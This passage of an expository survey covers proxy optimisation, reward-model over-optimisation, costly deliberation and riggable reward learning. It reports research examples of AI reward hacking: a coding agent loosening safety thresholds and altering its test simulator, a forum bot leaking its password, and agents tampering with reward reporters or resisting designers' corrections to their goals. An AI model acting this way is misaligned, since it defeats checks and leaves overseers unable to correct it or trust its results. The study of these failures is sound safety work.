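A measure can also be wrong because it ignores part of what matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the state of the world as a list of attributes, all of them good, that compete for limited resources. The true utility depends on every attribute, while the proxy depends on only some. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

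One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can sum to at most 100, and none can fall below 0. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 2 and the other two at 6, so the true utility is 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement quality, it may pass through a state where all four attributes are at 5 and utility reaches its maximum of 20. But the proxy can still rise, and the system ends with revenue and engagement quality at 7.07 and the other two at 0. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

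Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. Otherwise the agent could raise its score by lowering one of them further and using the freed resources for something the proxy counts. This need not be a disaster, so they add a condition called compactness, which roughly means that pushing any attribute far enough leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below any chosen level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy can drive true utility arbitrarily low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

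In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. Suppose true utility is happiness plus beauty, x + y, where neither can fall below 0 and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This lowers true utility from 6 to about 4.25 if the agent starts with 3 units of each, but raises it slightly, from 4, if the agent starts with 2 units of each. Compactness holds in both cases. It is too weak to guarantee harm because the theorem also needs omitted attributes to be able to fall very low, and here they can't. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can clearly do harm even with such a limit.

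Neth proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, every best possible state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum, so fully optimising the proxy can't lead to a best possible state. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and any possible state where it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Fully optimising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing.

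Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but a designer can use it to check whether the measure ignores anything whose complete loss no other gain could make up for. It is also stricter than necessary. In the content example, the system could lose all diversity and still reach a utility of 17.3 by raising the other three attributes. The same is true of well-being, so Actual Balance does not hold, yet the proxy still does harm because it sacrifices both at once. The conclusion follows if losing all the omitted features together would be worse than the present.

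All these results describe where optimisation ends up, and none shows how soon the harm begins.

As a remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy repeatedly. At each update, the designer includes the attributes where extra resources would currently add the most utility. Near the current state, any gain in this proxy is then a gain in true utility. In the content example, the proxy should include revenue and engagement until all four attributes are level at 5, and then the system should stop.

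This works only if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't move far between updates. So an agent that optimises hard enough to change the world twice as fast needs updates twice as often. As Neth points out, choosing the attributes also requires the designer to know how much each one matters in each state, and people use proxies largely because they can't measure this.

### How reward models fail under pressure

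Developers of language models meet the problem when they train a model to score well on a learned reward model. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton first released the classic measurements in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimised against proxy models trained on its labels, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recounts. The gold score at first rose with the square root of the distance from the original language model, then levelled off or fell. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the widening gap between the proxy's score and the reference score as the degree of over-optimisation.

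Distance here is the relative entropy between the new model's answers and the old one's. For a system that generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, this distance is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 answers. Because that bound grows roughly with log n, the square-root shape matches the itinerary example, where the winner's value grew with √(2 log n).

True quality does not always rise and then fall as a proxy is optimised harder. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, since the ranking is still right. True quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, fall and then recover, or stay the same. In one production system that Wahi describes, changing a prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent.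 The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

**More data.** Gao and his co-authors found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the curve. Aouad and colleagues derive one. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted distance from the original model, σ the spread of true quality and p the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true quality is at most

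σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit on data arises because, in their model, comparisons give no information about answers that don't appear in them, and M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. However long the agent searches, it is in effect choosing the best of about 2pM candidates.

To test the rule, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the number of candidates, up to 8,192, at which the gold score peaked. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the height of the peak, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and M itself explained 57.1 per cent. The explanation for the formula fits the experiment less well than the formula does, because the test prompts were all new and the proxies could succeed only by generalising from answers they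 had seen.

If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent. Yet the value of one more comparison falls roughly as 1/M, which is slower than in the holiday budget. If 1,000 comparisons are worth making at one level of stakes, about 8,700 are worth making when the stakes are ten times as high. The square-root rule would give about 3,200.

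Another way to refine the measure is to average the scores of several reward models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that this removes only the errors that the models don't share. If J models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.375 are equivalent to two independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation never raises that number to three.

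Afrin and Shihab also prove that the score of the highest-scoring of K candidates overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset, where v reflects the size of the averaged error. If the errors are normal, the five judges in the example halve v, so the bound for 1,024 candidates is the same as it was for 32 with one judge. A modest reduction in error can therefore allow a much wider search, provided that the errors have thin tails.

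The measured benefits were smaller. In a test on school mathematics problems, a weak language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and reward models chose among them. On average, a panel of five reward models chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model (confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). Using the plain average of its scores, the panel chose a correct answer for 10 per cent of the problems, although about 37 per cent had a correct answer among the 32. With only 120 test problems and so few correct answers, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

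A more cautious system penalises uncertainty by lowering an answer's score when the judges disagree about it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes two established versions, one that uses the panel's lowest score and one that subtracts a tunable multiple of the variance. It proposes that a reward model should instead output a probability distribution, which a formula would convert into the adjusted score.

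In the mathematics test, neither using the lowest score nor penalising disagreement did detectably better than the plain average. One reason may be that disagreement reveals only the errors that judges don't share. Suppose five judges all give 8 to a long, empty answer because they all overrate length, while a good answer gets 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The averages are 8 and 7.8, and any penalty for disagreement increases the empty answer's lead. Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone can never reveal such a shared error. Finding it takes outside evidence, such as a check of whether the answer is correct.

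### Refining the measure or optimising it less

With normal errors, the only reason to limit the search is the effort it takes. The assistant can put that effort into scoring more itineraries or scoring each one more accurately. Suppose one observation per itinerary gives an error of 1, so that halving the error takes four. With 10 itineraries, that is 30 extra observations, and the assistant would do just as well by scoring 14 more itineraries once each. With 100 itineraries, it is 300 extra observations, but matching the benefit by wider search would take about 700 more itineraries. If generating new itineraries takes no effort, wider search therefore needs fewer observations at first, and refinement needs fewer once the search is already wide.

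When errors are rare but enormous, searching less is an easier remedy than refining the measure. An assistant that compares 1,000 itineraries when one in 100 has the bug gets an average of 0. Comparing only 23 raises that to 1.53, while making the bug ten times rarer and still comparing 1,000 raises it to only 1.19. Refinement then increases the highest average the assistant can get. With the rarer bug, the best search compares about 140 itineraries and gets 2.28.

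When a proxy omits some attributes, the agent can exercise restraint by leaving those attributes unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that gains in a suitable proxy are then real gains. In the content example, a system that keeps diversity and well-being at 6 reaches a utility of 19.5, against 20 with a perfect measure and 14.1 with the proxy fully optimised. Neth suggests acquiring the true measure if doing so uses less utility than the gap between the best state and the one the proxy leads to, which is 5.9 here. That limit is too high for a designer who can use restraint, because the perfect measure then adds only 0.5. If diversity and well-being had started at 1, restraint would have reached only 16, and the perfect measure would have added 4. Refinement is most valuable when the present state is already poor in whatever the measure ignores. Restraint is also difficult, because the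 agent has to avoid disturbing things that nobody has listed for it.

Stopping when things get worse requires less knowledge. Neth considers a designer who can't measure true utility but can tell whether it is rising or falling. When it falls, the designer halts the agent and looks for a better proxy. Checking the direction is a limited form of refinement, and it usually takes much less effort than developing a complete measure. But the harm may appear only after a delay or have a cause other than the agent, and the agent has to allow people to stop it.

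For reward models, Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that K should grow in step with log(pM). Beyond that point, reducing K doesn't lower expected quality, while raising the limit by one unit takes 2.7 times as many comparisons. Below it, optimising more is the more efficient way to improve. Their experiments confirm the height of the peak, but they didn't test whether it occurs at the distance the formula recommends.

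### Can a better measure be enough for a very capable agent?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to give a very capable agent to make a fixed objective safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. In one example, a utility company's coding agent scores well if there are few power cuts and its code passes simulated tests. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. A less able agent would struggle to get any change to the code accepted.

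They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set somewhere between two baselines. The upper baseline is the value achieved by an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes, and so does little of consequence. The lower baseline is roughly the value achieved by a capable agent that maximises an arbitrary objective. They prove that avoiding catastrophe takes at least D/p bits of information about the true objective where, roughly, D is the information needed to pick out a safe outcome and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. If p is small, the designer has to identify many safe outcomes in advance, because most will turn out to be impossible.

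Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective brings 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer has to supply at least 4 billion bits. A human comparison supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 billion comparisons. The largest set in Aouad and colleagues' experiments had 300,000. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind, perhaps terabytes for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes.

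The result depends heavily on how far the agent can generalise. The basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension allows for clusters of outcomes with equal value, and p becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable cluster. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance is still tiny, but they assume that the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. A capable agent could almost always reach some future in which the power stays on and nobody has tampered with the safety settings. If all such futures formed one cluster, the bound would be only a few bits. So better specification is hopeless if good outcomes are scattered in small, unpredictable clusters, but the theorem doesn't establish that they are.

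Marklund and colleagues also prove that if the designer chooses the proxy well, some limited level of optimisation can beat the upper baseline, however little information the designer provides. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It guarantees that a suitable level exists, but gives no way to find it and no minimum for the gain.

Both theorems concern an objective that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. The requirement is so large because the designer has to provide for every environment the agent might meet. An agent that could ask questions later would need to learn only about the outcomes it could reach. In the numerical example, that might take closer to 4 bits than 4 billion, if people could judge the outcomes the agent described. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

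## Can an agent afford to work out how much to refine?

An agent that can ask questions as it goes still has to decide when to stop asking. The formulas for this need inputs, such as the stakes and the chance that an answer will change the choice, and estimating those inputs takes effort. So the holiday assistant has to decide how long to spend deciding how many questions to ask, and then how long to spend making that decision. Lin points out in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that people do stop at some point in daily life, and asks what makes it rational to stop there.

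Expected-utility theory ignores the time and effort that thinking takes. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) quotes a remark by the statistician Leonard Savage about a person betting on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize.

Adding the effort of thinking to the problem leads to an infinite regress, as Conlisk explains in *Why Bounded Rationality?*. Let P be the problem of finding the best action, and let F(P) be the problem of choosing how much effort to spend on P. Solving F(P) also takes effort, which F(P) leaves out. Including that effort gives a third problem, F(F(P)), and so on. F(P) is often more complicated than P, so an agent without the resources to solve P has no obvious way to solve F(P).

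The amount at stake often shrinks from one problem to the next. When the assistant divided a holiday budget, misjudging the stakes by a factor of four lost it only 0.5, so perfect advice about how many questions to ask would have been worth no more than that. But the stakes don't shrink in the sailing and camping example, where the whole gain depends on whether the assistant asks any questions.

### Settling for good enough

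In the 1930s the economist Herbert Simon studied how two public agencies in Milwaukee ran the city's playgrounds. The agencies' heads agreed on the objectives but kept disagreeing about how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have balanced the marginal returns, but Simon explains in his 1978 Nobel lecture that they couldn't, because nobody could measure what another dollar would achieve in either use. He makes the same objection to the textbook rule for search, which is to continue until the marginal cost equals the marginal return, because someone who finds a choice too complex to optimise will seldom be able to estimate those quantities.

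Simon's alternative is satisficing, in which the agent sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it. His example in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953) is someone selling a house who accepts the first offer that meets an acceptable price, such as $15,000. The agent also has less to find out, because it needs details only about options that might be satisfactory. Simon worked through two chess combinations of about eight moves each and had to explore only about 100 lines of play to analyse each one completely.

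Suppose hotels have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and checking each one subtracts 0.02 from the value the assistant gets. The table shows what it can expect from different aspiration levels.

| Aspiration level | Hotels checked, on average | Value of the hotel booked | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
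| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.0 |

The best level is 0.8, but anything from 0.6 to 0.9 does nearly as well. An assistant that aims far too high, though, spends more on checking than any hotel is worth.

But to find the best level, the assistant would need to know how the hotels' values are distributed. Simon avoids this by letting the aspiration level adapt. It rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so an assistant that began at 0.99 would soon lower its level. He suggests that in the long run this might match the best possible search.

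In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) objects that satisficing doesn't end the regress. The agent still has to choose a starting level for what counts as good enough, an order in which to examine the options, and a way to adjust that level, and it could deliberate about each. Satisficing can also lead to poor choices. Thorstad describes a traveller who wants a room under $150 within five miles of a conference. She rejects an excellent $100 room six miles away and then books a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Simon gives up any guarantee of the best choice for the effort in return for a method that a person can carry out.

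### Putting a value on each computation

In the late 1980s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an act. Simulating a day of an itinerary, for example, uses computing resources, and its benefit is the expected improvement in the assistant's eventual choice. *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out the formal version, which has the same structure as Boutilier's method for questioning a user but replaces questions with computations. The value of a computation is how much the decision is expected to improve if the agent performs it and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for the resources used by the whole sequence.

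Assuming the agent continues optimally brings back the regress, because the agent would have to plan all its later thinking before it could value the next step. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, instead valued each step of thinking as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption doesn't hold in general. Even so, their Othello program soundly beat a standard search program that scored positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

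Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that if this shortcut favours another computation, so does the best plan. But the shortcut can be wrong when it favours stopping, as it was about sailing and camping. Stopping is guaranteed to be right only if the shortcut would also favour stopping in every state the agent could reach by thinking further.

They also prove that the average number of computations in the best plan is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. In the sailing and camping example, perfect information is worth 1.5. If each question reduces utility by 0.5, the assistant can rule out any plan that asks more than three questions on average, without working out the best plan.

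A particular run can exceed this limit. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Perfect information is worth about 0.083. If each simulation of the second option lowers the agent's utility by 0.005, the agent should continue until its simulated successes and failures differ by two. About one time in 650, it will still be undecided after 16 simulations, and the next one will bring the total loss to 0.085. It should run that simulation anyway, because it can't recover what it has already lost and its evidence is as evenly balanced as it was at the start.

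An agent could do much less planning if it could score each option separately and always investigate the one with the highest score. This is possible in some bandit problems, where the score is called a Gittins index. Hay and colleagues show by example that it is not possible for computations in general. In their example, option A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with both values equally likely in each case. The agent can also choose a fallback whose value it knows. Learning the exact value of A or B subtracts 0.2 from the agent's result. The table gives the expected result after these deductions.

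| Value of the fallback | Check A first | Check B first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.0125 |
| 1 | 1.1375 | 1.2 |

With a fallback of 0, the agent should check A first. With a fallback of 1, it should check B first, because if B turns out to be worth only 0.25, the agent can take the fallback instead. A and B are the same in both cases, so no score that depends on each option alone can give the right order in both. The wrong order loses only about 0.04 or 0.06 here, so such a score might still serve as an approximation.

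Exact planning can also take longest when the penalty for thinking is small. Suppose an agent compares a known option with an uncertain one that either succeeds or fails, and initially considers every success rate equally likely. Hay and colleagues show that the best plan then never needs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the penalty for each simulation. The time needed to compute that plan grows with 1/c², so if the penalty becomes ten times smaller, planning takes a hundred times as long. Hay and colleagues recommend exact planning mainly when each simulation carries a large penalty or the decision is critical.

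Hay and colleagues used an approximation for the game of Go. Their program estimated an upper limit on the value of further simulations, stopped when this limit fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small board, it won 64 per cent of its games against a standard method. The gain came partly from better choices of which moves to simulate. Hay and colleagues set the threshold by playing trial games beforehand, so the program didn't have to work it out.

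### Can the regress be closed?

Lipman tries to show that optimising with costly thought is at least consistent. In his example, an agent can take $100 or a second payment, which is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent knows this rule but not which amount the second payment is. A realistic model has to let the agent try to compute the answer, and it must then also represent the agent's doubts about how hard the computation will be. The agent might resolve those doubts by buying a book of algorithms, but the book would raise further doubts.

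Lipman looks for a point at which this expansion stops because the list of options already includes every way the agent could learn more about the options on it. The finite levels (one, two, three and so on) are not always enough, because a plan might include a computation about every level and so belong to none of them. Lipman therefore extends the sequence beyond the finite levels. The list eventually stops growing, provided that no single computation can reveal too much. The finite levels are enough if each computation has finitely many possible answers and draws on finitely many levels, and if the number of steps is limited.

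The proof answers the charge that a theory of limited agents contradicts itself when it assumes an optimal way of deciding, but it doesn't help the assistant decide. In Lipman's account, the theorist goes through the sequence, while the agent takes the option it perceives as best, and its perceptions may be badly wrong. Conlisk doubts that the end of such a sequence would describe any real decision maker, and advises economists to model P and F(P) and ignore the rest.

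Thorstad thinks the levels don't need a common solution. A choice of hotel, the method that produced it and the decision to use that method can each be judged on their own merits. A traveller may book the wrong room by a sensible method. On many views, people face only the first few levels, because they can't deliberate about the higher ones. This removes the threat of an infinite task, but an agent still needs a way to get a good method.

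### Choosing the rule in advance

The method can come from a designer, from evolution or from training. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose judging an agent by its program instead of by each action or step of reasoning. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its hardware can run would do better in the environments it faces. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, notes that such a program must exist, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs. Cognitive scientists apply a similar idea to people, called resource rationality, which means making the best use of limited time and computing power. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) treats choosing computations as a formal decision problem so that a computer can find good strategies.

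An agent with such a program follows a rule that stops at good times on average, so it doesn't need to calculate when to stop. It can make sense for a designer to look for that rule because its benefits recur. In the budget example, perfect advice on the number of questions was worth 0.5 for one client. If 100,000 clients use the assistant, the same advice is worth 50,000 in total, which could justify a long series of tests.

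The designer still has to decide how long to look for a better rule, so part of the regress remains. Evolution and training avoid deliberation, but they may not find the best rule. According to Conlisk, an agent can learn the right amount of effort by adaptation only if it faces a long series of problems that stay difficult, the best amount of effort is the same in each, and the agent converges on that amount. An assistant that learned when to stop by planning weekend trips could easily ask too few questions when a client needs to travel for surgery.

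Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, give an example of learned stopping. They trained a 35-billion-parameter language model on simulated inventory, delivery and negotiation tasks, then tested it on other kinds of task. In one test, the model could inspect any of 14 candidates, each at its own price, before claiming one. Both the trained and untrained versions found the candidate they later claimed, worth 93.29, within a few inspections. The trained model stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27 in total, and finished with 66.29. The untrained model inspected all 14 for 134 and finished with −40.71. Its extra inspections would have improved its result only if they had revealed a candidate worth more than 200.

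Shen and colleagues present this single pair of runs as an illustration. Over 100 search tasks, training raised the average score only from 0.310 to 0.376, where 0 is the result of inspecting everything and 1 is the best result possible with hindsight. The score rose much more, from 0.350 to 0.767, on tasks where the model saw options one at a time and couldn't return to one it had passed. The model had not trained on either kind of task, and the results come from one training run.

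Training made the model inspect less elsewhere, but in a stock-planning task it made the model inspect more. The untrained model looked at four of the eight products before committing to a plan, and it ran out of money before the most valuable product reached its peak. The trained model looked at all eight and found the best plan.

### What simple rules can promise

A designer who can't run a long search for the best program can still give the agent a simple rule, such as spending a fixed share of the stakes on refinement. This rule limits how much the agent can waste, and in some problems it comes reasonably close to the best result. In the budget example, the assistant should spend 1 per cent of the stakes when they are 100. If it always spends 1 per cent, it spends too little when the stakes are below 100 and too much when they are above it. But for stakes between 10 and 1,000, its loss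 plus its spending on refinement is at most about 1.74 times the minimum.

Limiting questions to a fixed share of the safe option's value works badly when answers are useful only in combination. Suppose each question about sailing or camping lowers the assistant's payoff by 0.4, and the assistant may give up at most 5 per cent of the safe option's value of 10, which is 0.5. After asking about sailing, it can't also ask about camping, so it loses 0.4 for an answer that can't change its choice. With a limit of 0.8, it could have followed the best plan and gained 0.9 on average, after subtracting the loss from asking. The rule also wastes the whole share when one option is best whatever the answers are.

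Another rule is to stop once the leading option has stayed the same for a set number of observations. This requires no probabilities or estimate of the stakes. In the search task, the untrained model had found its eventual choice by the second inspection. Stopping after three more inspections without a change of leader would have reduced its total from 14 inspections to five.

This rule stops the agent too early when changing its choice would take more answers than the rule waits for. In the sailing and camping example, an assistant that stops after one observation without a change never asks the second question. When two options are almost equally good, the lead may keep changing, so the assistant keeps asking even though either option would do. A limit on total spending contains that loss. The limit doesn't help when every observation has the same error, as when all the judges overrate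 length, because the wrong option can then keep a steady lead.

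## When does refinement become self-serving?

Refinement becomes self-serving when an agent refines its measure of success badly because it gains by doing so, through a higher score or less work. It can steer what it learns towards a convenient goal, stop when the evidence happens to look good, or leave the burden of its questions to other people. This differs from the error a limited agent may make when it asks too many or too few questions because it can't work out the right number.

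### Steering what is learned

Armstrong and colleagues study agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. In their example, a child deciding between two careers asks one parent for advice and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Whether the child is learning anything depends on how the parents would answer.

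If the parents always agree, the right career is a fact that the child can discover but can't change, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. In general, a learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment fix the probability of each reward function, and the agent's experience is only evidence about those facts.

Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". The child can then choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. Formally, the expected reward function is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probabilities the agent expects to end up assigning them. A process is riggable if the agent's policy can change this average, and unriggable otherwise. Unriggability therefore means that the reflection condition holds for the reward function under every policy the agent might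 follow.

A process can be unriggable and still influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The child has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks, so it can't shift the average. But if its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", the answer still depends on which parent the child asks, and no earlier fact settled what that answer would be.

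In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. White's victory is the goal half the time with or without the swap, so the average reward function doesn't change and the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

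Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But the facts in the equivalent process may be strange. For the child with two independent parents, the "right" reward function when both would say "banker" is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's reward, which nobody would choose as a description of what the child ought to want.

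### Paying to be told the convenient answer

Suppose the child loses 1 by asking its mother, whichever career is right. If banking is right, asking the mother brings 9 and asking the father brings 10. If medicine is right, asking the mother brings 0 and asking the father brings 1. Asking the father is better by either measure, but the child still asks its mother because it mistakenly compares the 9 it will get as a banker, scored by one measure, with the 1 it will get as a doctor, scored by the other. By the same reasoning, it would accept any penalty below 9.

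Armstrong and colleagues say that such an agent sacrifices reward with certainty, because another policy is sure to do better under every candidate reward function. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this if it follows its best policy. They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling keeps the rule for learning but replaces the candidate reward functions with others in a consistent way. Riggability is therefore a flaw in the rule for learning, but whether it leads to a certain loss depends on the reward functions. For example, if asking the mother carries no penalty, the child loses nothing by asking her under either reward function.

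The idea was tested with a simulated robot on a small grid. Money lies one square north of the robot, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Reaching the money is worth 10 if "banker" is right, reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 if "doctor" is right, and every move subtracts 0.1. The standard robot adopts the answer of the first parent it visits, and until then it weights the two reward functions equally. True value here means value according to the mother's answer.

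| What the robot knows | What the standard robot does | Value it expects | True value | True value for the counterfactual robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

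In the first case, the robot already knows what its mother will say, but its rule counts only an answer it has received, so it makes five moves where one would do. In the second case, it also knows the answer but avoids asking. Until it asks, half of the banker's reward of 10 still counts, which is more than it could get as a doctor. The value of information is zero in both cases, because a robot that acted on what it knew would do the same thing whether or not it asked. The standard robot instead decides whether to ask based on which choice gives it the higher score.

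In the third case, the robot asks its father because he is nearer. Choosing the nearer source is a mistake only if the farther one is a better guide. The low true value depends on the assumption that the mother is right whenever the parents disagree. If the father were right instead, the standard robot would get its 5.2, and a robot that walked to the mother would get only 2.25.

The post *rigging is a form of wireheading* gives a more practical example. Wireheading means interfering with one's own reward signal instead of earning the reward. A bot that runs a forum gets a reward for admitting authorized users, and it checks whether users are authorized by asking for a password. The bot can raise its reward by telling users the password before asking for it.

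### The counterfactual remedy

The robot in the last column of the table follows a different rule, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. If a designer tells an agent to maximise the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence its goal. If the designer instead specifies whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. The remedy is to specify the function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but that message isn't evidence of what people would have written without the agent.

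To apply this to any learning process, the designer picks a default policy. The agent's goal is then the reward function it would have learned by following that policy, even if it does something else. In the grid, the default is to walk straight to the mother, so the goal is whatever she would say. The robot goes directly to the money or the stethoscope if it can predict her answer, and asks her if it can't.

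The designer must choose a good default, and the agent must be able to work out what would have happened under it. If the default is that nobody switches the agent on, the goal is limited to what people would have worked out without its help, which is a serious loss if its questions would have helped them think. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while the agent runs is almost certain to be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

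A learning process can be inaccurate even if the agent can't influence its result. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post about the same results, describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If the AI picks a guard at random and accepts the answer, it doesn't influence what it learns, but it will be wrong half the time. Investigating which guard is honest, and accepting that guard's answer once it is sure, seems more accurate, but an AI that expects an inconvenient answer can then stop investigating just before it is sure, or take control of the honest guard.

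An uninfluenceable process also doesn't protect the people whose reactions the agent measures, because it stops the agent from choosing its measure but not from exploiting a bad one. One reader of the post objects that even if a reward function that counts a teacher's smiles is fixed from the start, so that the agent has no influence over its goal, the agent can still score well by giving the teacher drugs that cause smiling.

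### Judging a change of goal by the current goal

Another way to stop an agent from adopting an easier goal is to have it judge the change by the goal it has now. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. They compare three kinds of agent:

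- A "hedonistic" agent rates the future by the utility function it will have then, so it makes the replacement.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but doesn't foresee how the replacement would change its behaviour. It is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses its current utility function and foresees the effect. It leaves the function alone, because a version of itself that is satisfied with any result would win fewer games.

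*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that a realistic agent, which anticipates the effects of self-modification and judges them by its current utility function, makes only changes that leave its behaviour optimal by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Neither result requires the designer to penalise self-modification.

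The realistic agent treats a correction the same way as a corruption. Everitt and colleagues point out that it will resist designers who want to repair a badly specified goal. If learning works by changing the agent's utility function, the agent has an incentive to become one that no longer learns.

The robot on the grid shows the same problem. If it judges every plan by its initial goal, which gives half the weight to each career, no answer could make a different destination look better. It therefore takes the money at once in all three cases, without rigging the answer or learning it. The true values of this choice are 9.9, −0.1 and 4.9.

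An agent can avoid self-serving refinement by keeping its goal fixed and treating its uncertainty as a belief about that goal, as in adaptive utility. For example, a child who wants to pursue whichever career is right for them can judge a question by that current goal and still want an honest answer.

Even then, the chess agent could leave its utility function alone and tamper with the program that reports who has won. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes designs that remove the incentive to do this.

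### Can an honest agent bias its own inquiry?

Someone who wants to believe that their colleagues like them could talk mostly to the friendliest ones. Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that this can't work if they know they are doing it and respond properly to the evidence. They already expect praise from friendly colleagues, so only unexpectedly warm praise should raise their confidence, and lukewarm praise should lower it. Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if the inquirer expects it, on average, to increase support for that claim.

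The same reasoning applies to the child. If the mother would say "banker" whatever the truth was, her answer is no evidence about the right career. Rigging works because the child's rule treats the answer as final, regardless of why the child chose to ask that parent.

Salow sets aside some exceptions. A person might arrange to forget how they selected the evidence, or exploit a known weakness in their own reasoning, for instance by printing one side of the case in an attractive font. An AI agent can do something similar if one part of it selects the evidence and another part sees only the result.

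### Stopping when the score looks good

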